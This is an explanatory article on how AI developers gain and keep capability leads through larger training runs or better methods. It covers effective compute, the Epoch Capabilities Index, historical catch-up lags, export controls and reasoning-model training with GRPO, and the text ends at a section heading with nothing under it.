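# New methods versus larger training runs as sources of AI capability leads

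## Two ways to get ahead, and how a lead is measured

Among companies that develop large AI models, one usually has a better model than the rest. The frontier is the best performance any model has reached at a given date. A developer's capability lead over a rival is how much earlier its best model reaches a given level of performance than the rival's does. Developers gain leads by training with more computing power than their rivals or by finding a better way to train. A rival needs chips, electricity and money to match a larger training run, whereas matching a better method takes knowledge, which can come from a published paper or an employee who changes jobs.

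How long leads last also matters for safety, because a developer can use the time to take precautions. A team that expects to stay a year ahead can test its system for months and still finish first, while a team whose advantage will vanish in eight weeks has a reason to skip the tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each has an incentive to finish first even if that means skimping on precautions. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choices alone, the danger can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. It also rises when teams know more about each other. The model is simplified in that it has a single finish line, whereas real developers release several models a year.

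### Training, and what more compute buys

Most frontier systems are large language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the procedure makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Some developers also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone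 can download.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run probably used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took roughly 24 times as much compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI has listed it as the largest known run.

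Developers pay for such runs because of scaling laws. A scaling law is an observed regularity: if a developer keeps its method fixed and enlarges the run, performance improves by a predictable amount, and each multiplication of compute by the same factor brings about the same improvement. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP therefore helps about as much as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step uses ten times the compute of the first. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wrote the relation as

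capability = *k* · ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the return to compute and *b* stands for the quality of the method. (This *k* is theirs alone; the letter has another use below.) They estimated the slope from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share one recipe and differ mainly in size. On their scale a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate is rough, with four models to a family and slopes from 0.12 to 0.20. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a similar result for Llama 3.1 and for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with capability measured as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.

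### Scaling leads, method leads and effective compute

A scaling lead comes from training with more compute, using methods that rivals also know. GPT-4 is the standard example. A method lead comes from a training technique, architecture or data recipe that rivals do not yet use, as with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Most leads mix the two. Developers seldom enlarge a run without changing the recipe, and they may need a large run to learn whether a new recipe works. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

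Researchers put both kinds of advantage into one unit, effective compute:

*E* = *A* × *C*

Here *C* is training compute and *A* is the method's efficiency relative to an older reference method. If better filtering of the training data lets a developer reach the same performance with half the operations, *A* has doubled, which is equivalent to keeping the old method and doubling the compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which training compute would have to rise, under the old method, to match the new method's performance. To estimate it, analysts fit a curve to the scores of old-method models plotted against their training compute. They find the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score, then divide by the compute of the old-method model that the new one started from. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated o1's gain over its likely predecessor,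 GPT-4o, at about nine on a set of hard science questions.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 illustrate the formula. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four weeks after Grok 4, and it did better across benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Yet Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a seventh of Grok 4's. If effective compute determines capability, OpenAI's method was at least 7.6 times as efficient. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative, so the factor could be well off, but ranking the models by compute alone would have put them in the wrong order.

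The formula works less well in two cases. With distillation, analysts usually count only the smaller model's compute and leave out that of the larger model that produced its training data, which overstates *A*. Some methods also produce larger gains with more compute, so *A* depends on *C* and the two factors can't be fully separated.

### From an advantage to a length of time

Suppose a leader releases a model with *k* times the effective compute of anything its rivals can train that day, and suppose the rivals' effective compute grows *g*-fold a year through ordinary progress, without anyone copying the leader. After *t* years the rivals have *gᵗ* times what they started with. They draw level when *gᵗ* = *k*, which gives

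*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

A lead is the time until a rival reaches a fixed level, so the leader's own later progress does not affect it. If *k* = 10, close to the gain from the first reasoning models, and *g* = 12, then *t* = 2.30 / 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. A hundredfold advantage would last only twice as long.

Whether 12 is a realistic value for *g* depends on the growth rates of *C* and *A*. The growth rate of *C* is fairly well established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six). Company spending is consistent with that figure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Since a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, those budgets would buy roughly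 4.5 to 6 times as much computing power each year, though some of it goes to serving users. The total computing power of new AI chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the leading companies can keep up their pace only by taking a larger share of the supply.

The growth of *A* is much less certain. Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho and colleagues earlier estimated about sixfold, with results from 1 to 50 across the Llama families. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, one of several low figures collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the expected rate at about twentyfold, despite its title. That figure measures how fast the compute needed to reach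 an already achieved level falls, so it includes whatever latecomers gain by imitation and fits the no-copying formula least well.

| Annual growth in *A* | *g*, with compute growing fivefold | A tenfold advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4× (the worked case) | 12 | 11 months |
| 3.5× (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*) | 17.5 | just under 10 months |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 30 | 8 months |
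| 10× (Epoch AI) | 50 | 7 months |
| 20× (MIRI) | 100 | 6 months |

So 12 is a cautious value, and on Epoch AI's central figures *g* is nearer 50. The length of a lead changes less than the inputs do, because the formula takes logarithms. Across Anson Ho's whole interval for *A*, *g* rises from 10 to 250, but the time a tenfold advantage lasts falls only from twelve months to five.

A deeper problem is that *g* can differ between rivals. Anson Ho concedes that one of his own papers made the "clearly false" assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the growth estimate as much as nine times too fast. The assumption fails whenever one laboratory has a method lead, and the relevant *g* is then the nearest rival's. If that rival's compute grew fivefold a year while its methods did not improve, it would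 need 17 months to make up a factor of ten. If it learned the leader's method after three months, the advantage from that method would end then, regardless of the lead the formula gives.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Outsiders rarely know a model's effective compute, so they usually measure leads from test results. Single benchmarks serve badly for this, since new models soon score near 100% on them and the differences disappear. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them by mid-2026 according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

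expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C*ₘ − *D*)))

*C*ₘ is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link their tests. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so researchers can afterwards study how capability relates to either.

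One way to measure a lead is the catch-up lag, the time between a leader's release and the release of the first rival model that performs as well. In the table that Epoch AI compiled in September 2026, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The first model from another company to reach that level is Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.1, so the lag was a little over three months. A gap in scores can also be converted into time by dividing it by the yearly rise in the top score. That rise has been 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, so a five-point gap equals about four months at the faster rate and ten at the slower one.

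These conversions are approximate, despite the decimals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro and scored 149.97, so by a strict threshold it did not catch GPT-5. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record-holder of June 2026, extends about three points either side of its score, and three points is nearly three months of progress. Past scores also change because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive.

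The index gives each model a single number, but models have different strengths, so which company leads can depend on the subject. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity tests, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges, so a model that is far ahead in that field may look ordinary. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. The index does not count price or speed, which matter to anyone choosing a model.

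### Discovery, internal use and release

A method lead has at least three possible starting dates: when researchers find the method, when the developer begins to use a model built with it, and when the public can use that model. The discovery can come long before the other two. Anson Ho suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, so a developer could have had the idea years before it had a model large enough to benefit.

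The gap between the second date and the third is easier to document. Epoch AI's records date the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and the release of the version it tested to 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that the evaluation organisation obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first risk assessment of AI companies. METR's later figure for the pace of progress at Anthropic was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models, according to a summary by Globaia.

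Public data show only the third date. The true lag is the time between one developer's first working model and the other's. The public lag equals the true lag plus the time the rival holds its model back, minus the time the leader does. If both wait equally long, the two lags are the same. If the leader keeps its model inside the company for four months and the rival releases at once, a true lag of six months appears in the public record as two.

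## Leads from larger training runs

A developer that wants to match a rival's larger run needs money, chips, a data centre with enough power, training data, engineers who can run a large cluster, and several months. With enough money, it can get some of these within weeks, but others take longer whatever the budget, and the slowest largely determines how long a scaling lead lasts.

### What a rival must obtain

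Renting is the quickest way to get chips. In late November 2026, an hour on an Nvidia B300, a recent data-centre chip, cost $7.19, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, renting 100,000 B300s for 100 days would cost about $1.7 billion. A well-funded company could raise the money but might not find that many chips in one place. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4.5, its largest model of early 2025. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, recalling that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster," so the team had to learn to train across several.

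A company that owns enough chips for a larger training run must take them away from other work. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000. He said it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up about half its chips for three months, because it also needs them to serve users and run experiments.

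Power and buildings are hard to get quickly. At 700 watts each, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. A developer without a suitable site has to build one, with a grid connection or its own generators, and that generally takes longer than the training run.

Any large developer can collect text from the public web, but the supply of good text grows slowly. After GPT-4.5, members of OpenAI's team said they were "no longer compute constrained" on their best models and saw data as the new limit, according to a summary of their discussion by Weights & Biases, a machine learning tools company. Engineers are easier to get, since a rival can hire them from the leader, but few people have run a cluster of tens of thousands of chips.

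A large training run takes months, and so do the experiments before it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, several times the likely cost of all its final training runs that year. A rival that plans only for the cost of the final run will therefore budget far too little.

### GPT-3: seven months for one rival, two years for others

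OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2022 Ben Cottier studied who had built similar models, in a project for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The first was DeepMind, which finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Gopher outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. DeepMind did not describe it publicly until the end of 2021, so publication dates overstate the lag by about a year. DeepMind had also begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and Cottier thought its speed was unusual.

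Other companies took longer to match GPT-3. The South Korean company Naver and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs had models of roughly GPT-3's size after about a year. Google surpassed GPT-3 with PaLM, which it published in April 2022. Meta was the first developer to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, publishing OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after GPT-3.

Cottier ranked access to compute as the main obstacle and engineering expertise as the second. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90% interval: $5 million to $33 million) and that the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $49 million. Groups without that much money depended on sponsors. EleutherAI, an independent collective, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on chips that the cloud company CoreWeave lent it for free. The model used less than a third of GPT-3's compute and performed worse.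 French research agencies gave BLOOM, a larger collaborative project, about €3 million in computing time.

Cottier also worked out how far skill can stand in for money:

total cost = price of the run at full speed × share of list price paid × experiment multiplier ÷ utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the engineers achieve, and the experiment multiplier is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run. At 2022 cloud prices, GPT-3's final training run would have cost $0.82 million on chips running at full speed. A top laboratory with its own hardware might pay 30% of list price, have an experiment multiplier of two and reach 50% utilisation, for a total of about $1 million. A small team might pay 63% of list price, have a multiplier of five and reach 30% utilisation, for a total of $8.6 million. Cottier thought four people with two years of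 relevant experience between them could achieve the small team's figures. A company with $10 million could therefore have copied GPT-3 without a first-rate team, while $100,000 would have been too little even for a first-rate team.

Google was slow to match GPT-3 even though it could probably have paid for such a model in 2020. Cottier attributed the delay to a lack of interest in scaling language models. Meanwhile, training a comparable model became cheaper. Meta's final run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of the cost of OpenAI's, mainly because newer chips did more work per dollar. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that training a smaller model on more text makes better use of compute. Cottier calculated that this approach cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by another factor of three.

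### GPT-4: about a year

Training GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as training GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it was the only model known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP until that November, when the start-up Inflection announced Inflection-2. The first models to match GPT-4 were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, with scores above GPT-4's on most of the benchmarks it reported, and opened it to the public in February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, just under a year after GPT-4.

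Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, and that training Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵. These figures are consistent with rivals catching up through training runs of similar size. The Opus estimate is weak evidence, though, because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 came close to GPT-4's performance, without equalling it, using 40% of the compute, so better methods were already replacing some of the compute.

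Anthropic was short of money and chips until late 2023, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion. Google had plenty of both, but its researchers were split between two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in April 2023. The merged group released Gemini less than eight months later. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then spent about seven months testing and adjusting it, so the true lag was longer than a year unless Anthropic held Opus back for as long.

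### GPT-4.5: a larger run without a lasting lead

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company trained it on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At the midpoints of those ranges and $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $430 million. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, it used about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twelve times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI's list of large models gives a much lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵, but at the same speed even the smallest cluster and shortest run in its ranges would exceed that. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's later judgement that GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5.

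The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), includes a comparison with GPT-4o, an older general model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month before:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
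| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all five tests, so the extra compute helped. It also answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini. But o3-mini, a far smaller reasoning model, was well ahead in mathematics, science and software repair. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet* (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 also lagged behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on programming tests. Anthropic told the newsletter Interconnects that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, perhaps a tenth of the cost of GPT-4.5.

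The model's size also made it expensive to use. OpenAI charged 15 times as much as it did for GPT-4o to process the same amount of input. In April 2025 it said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API on 14 July, less than five months after release, and offered GPT-4.1 instead. According to a TechCrunch story carried by Ammon News, a spokesperson described GPT-4.1 as similar or better in key areas "at a much lower cost."

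Some observers took GPT-4.5 as evidence that larger runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already suggested that more data and compute were bringing diminishing returns. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a narrower explanation in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). He wrote that pretraining was not "the optimal place to spend compute in 2025," because reasoning methods still offered easy gains. The table fits McGrew's account better, since a model that had stopped benefiting from scale would not have improved on GPT-4o so consistently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and keep the same performance. That would cancel nearly all of GPT-4.5's advantage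 over GPT-4.

The timing made this worse because a developer largely commits itself to a method when it starts a long run. OpenAI released o1 around the time its GPT-4.5 training run ended, five months before the public could use that model.

### Can a rival overcome a tenfold gap?

Many developers now have far less compute than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Training runs differed by a similar factor in mid-2025. The largest Chinese language model on Epoch AI's list was Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, at roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵. Grok 4, the largest known run, used 13 or 14 times as much compute as either.

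In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that better efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute, because a new technique narrows the gap only if the developer with less compute gains more from it. If both developers become twice as efficient, the ratio of their effective compute is still ten to one.

A poorer developer could gain by inventing better methods faster. Scarcity encourages it to take risks on techniques that save compute, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has produced several. But researchers need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and the richer companies can run more tests. They can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

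Copying the leader's methods takes fewer resources than inventing them, but leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models. Even a developer that learned a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to improve. Developers that copy also still need to run experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on these than on final training runs. Distillation favours the follower, and Epoch AI guessed that it narrows the gap several-fold without closing it.

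Epoch AI called its evidence "pretty limited" and did not rule out a breakthrough that would overturn its conclusion. DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks in January 2025, and Epoch estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. If those estimates are right, DeepSeek overcame a tenfold compute disadvantage on those benchmarks, which counts against the conclusion, though it did so in the unusual months just after a new method had appeared.

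A rival can follow closely behind the leader even if it can't close the gap. At the growth rates given earlier, a rival that always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute trails by a constant 6 to 11 months. Epoch AI's data are fairly consistent with this. Chinese and open-weight developers have fallen somewhat further behind the leaders in training compute, while the gap in capability has stayed roughly constant.

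### Diminishing returns and the choice of metric

The case for convergence starts from the scaling laws. Each further improvement takes more compute than the last, so a leader may spend increasing amounts on differences that matter less and less, while cheaper chips and better methods improve everyone else's models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines when this holds by comparing a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a "meek" one, whose budget never grows. Better hardware and methods raise the effective compute of both, but the frontier developer's rises faster.

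Let *P*(*C*) be performance at effective compute *C*, and let the two developers' compute grow by factors of *b* and *a* a year, with *b* > *a* > 1. The authors call a metric meek if

*P*(*bᵗC*₀) − *P*(*aᵗC*₀) → 0

as the number of years *t* grows, for every such *a* and *b* and every starting level *C*₀. Otherwise the metric is "mighty." Any metric with a maximum is meek, because both developers eventually approach the maximum. A metric without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, given some regularity in how it grows. A scale that rises with log *C*, such as the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, is therefore mighty: the gap is *t*(log *b* − log *a*), which increases every year.

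The same pair of models can converge on one metric and diverge on another. Fogelson and colleagues treat a test question as a series of pieces of text that the model must all get right, which makes accuracy equal to e^(−*LT*). Here *T* is the number of pieces and *L* is the model's loss, a measure of its error on each piece. Under a standard scaling law, halving *L* takes about 90 times the compute. Suppose both developers begin at 50% accuracy. The frontier developer's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, while the fixed-budget developer's grows 3.6-fold from better chips and methods alone. The formula then gives:

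| Years | Frontier developer | Fixed budget | Gap in accuracy | Fixed-budget error rate ÷ frontier error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 13 points | 2.3 |
| 10 | 98.5% | 91% | 8 points | 6 |
| 20 | 99.97% | 98.7% | 1.3 points | 40 |

The growth rates won't hold for twenty years, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. A user who checks every answer may soon stop noticing the difference in accuracy. But the frontier developer's advantage keeps growing when measured by error rate, which matters to users who want a model to work for days without supervision, because one mistake among thousands of steps can ruin the job.

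In the example, the frontier developer's lead measured in time grows even as the gap in accuracy closes. The fixed-budget developer needs 1.94 times as long to reach any given level (ln 12 / ln 3.6 = 1.94), so it reaches the frontier developer's fifth-year score only near the end of the tenth year. Convergence on a benchmark therefore does not imply that the follower's delay is shrinking.

Fogelson and colleagues' result concerns the long run, and they note that the gap on a bounded metric usually widens before it narrows. The result also depends on methods spreading, since the others improve more slowly if the leaders keep their best techniques secret. Epoch AI asked who can compete at the frontier over the next few years, and its answer can be right even if every fixed test eventually becomes easy for everyone. Where customers want the best model available, a small advantage may be enough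 to attract them.

For dangerous capabilities, reaching a fixed threshold often matters more than the size of a lead. If a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a stronger model adds less to the harm than the first one did. Developers with smaller budgets would reach such a threshold later, so restricting their compute would delay them but not stop them. For capabilities whose value has no upper limit, the same restriction could preserve a leader's advantage for as long as the restriction lasts.

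### Export controls and the Moonshot estimate

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 to keep companies from using remote access to get round the existing controls (BIS, 2026).

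According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send covered chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, under 2% of the smallest cluster that Epoch AI thinks could have trained GPT-4.5. The rule counts linked sites together, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until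 mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, unnamed people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. If each release brought only the usual improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed and fall about six months further behind each year, assuming the frontier kept its pace. It would lose less ground if it used the extra time to make each model better. The estimate assumes a complete cutoff, which licences, smuggling or domestic chips might prevent.

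Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation had already contributed to a delay. One of the newspaper's sources said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime the company released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times its size.

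## The lead from reasoning models

OpenAI itself developed the method that made GPT-4.5 look weak for its size. On 12 September 2024 the company released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. It was far better than earlier models at mathematics, science and programming, although OpenAI probably used little more compute to train it. DeepSeek released the first prominent rival ten weeks later.

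### How reasoning training works

A developer starts with a model that has finished pretraining and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, each with its working and a final answer.
2. A program scores the solutions. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests.
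3. The training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the solutions that scored above average and less likely to write the others.
4. The adjusted model moves on to new problems.

Nobody has to write out example solutions or judge the working. OpenAI has not published its own version of this loop, so the best-documented one is DeepSeek's. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the company used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It scores each solution against the others in its group:

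advantage of a solution = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 / 4) = 0.433.

| Solution | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second, third and fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 each |

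The procedure makes the correct solution considerably more likely and each wrong one slightly less likely. If three of the four solutions were correct, each correct one would get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

For this reason the loop needs a capable model to start from. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will produce at least one correct solution in 81% of such groups, but a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts will do so in only 1.6%. In an analysis of R1's training, Epoch AI judged that building a good, cheap base model was most of the difficulty.

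GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one update. Let ρ be the new model's probability of writing a solution divided by the old model's. For each solution, the procedure tries to increase

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × drift

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. Once a good solution has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, making it likelier still earns no further credit. The last term penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

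The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems in the supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. A rival could therefore have trained a reasoning model without GRPO, using more memory, computation and tuning.

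DeepSeek tested the loop alone on R1-Zero, a model that learned from no worked examples after pretraining. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in a required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also became much longer, although DeepSeek didn't reward length. The model went back over its working more often, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

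Writing out longer reasoning also helps when the model answers a question. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, so writing more applies more computation to the problem. It also lets the model build on intermediate results and correct mistakes. A developer can add still more computation by sampling many attempts at the same problem. OpenAI's o1 scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Unlike training, which the developer pays for once, this extra computation adds to the cost of every question.

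### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, attributes the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, which is the working it writes before an answer. Two charts show accuracy on AIME rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute in training and more in answering. The announcement includes these single-attempt scores:

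| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The model in the last column was not available to the public until December. OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o without knowing which was which. They strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

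On an outside test using visual puzzles unlike school mathematics or programming contests, however, OpenAI had hardly any lead over Anthropic. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on these puzzles, published the results a day after o1-preview's release. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 21.2% of the public puzzles and GPT-4o solved 9%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, solved 21% and took 0.3 minutes per puzzle, compared with 4.2 for o1-preview.

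OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems, the model's size or the compute it used. ARC Prize noted that OpenAI had also fixed the amount of thinking at an undisclosed level. In the system card, a safety report updated in December, OpenAI (2024) added only that the training data came from public, licensed and in-house sources. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Even so, the two charts gave rivals valuable evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked in a large model and continued to work as OpenAI added compute.

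### How large the gain was

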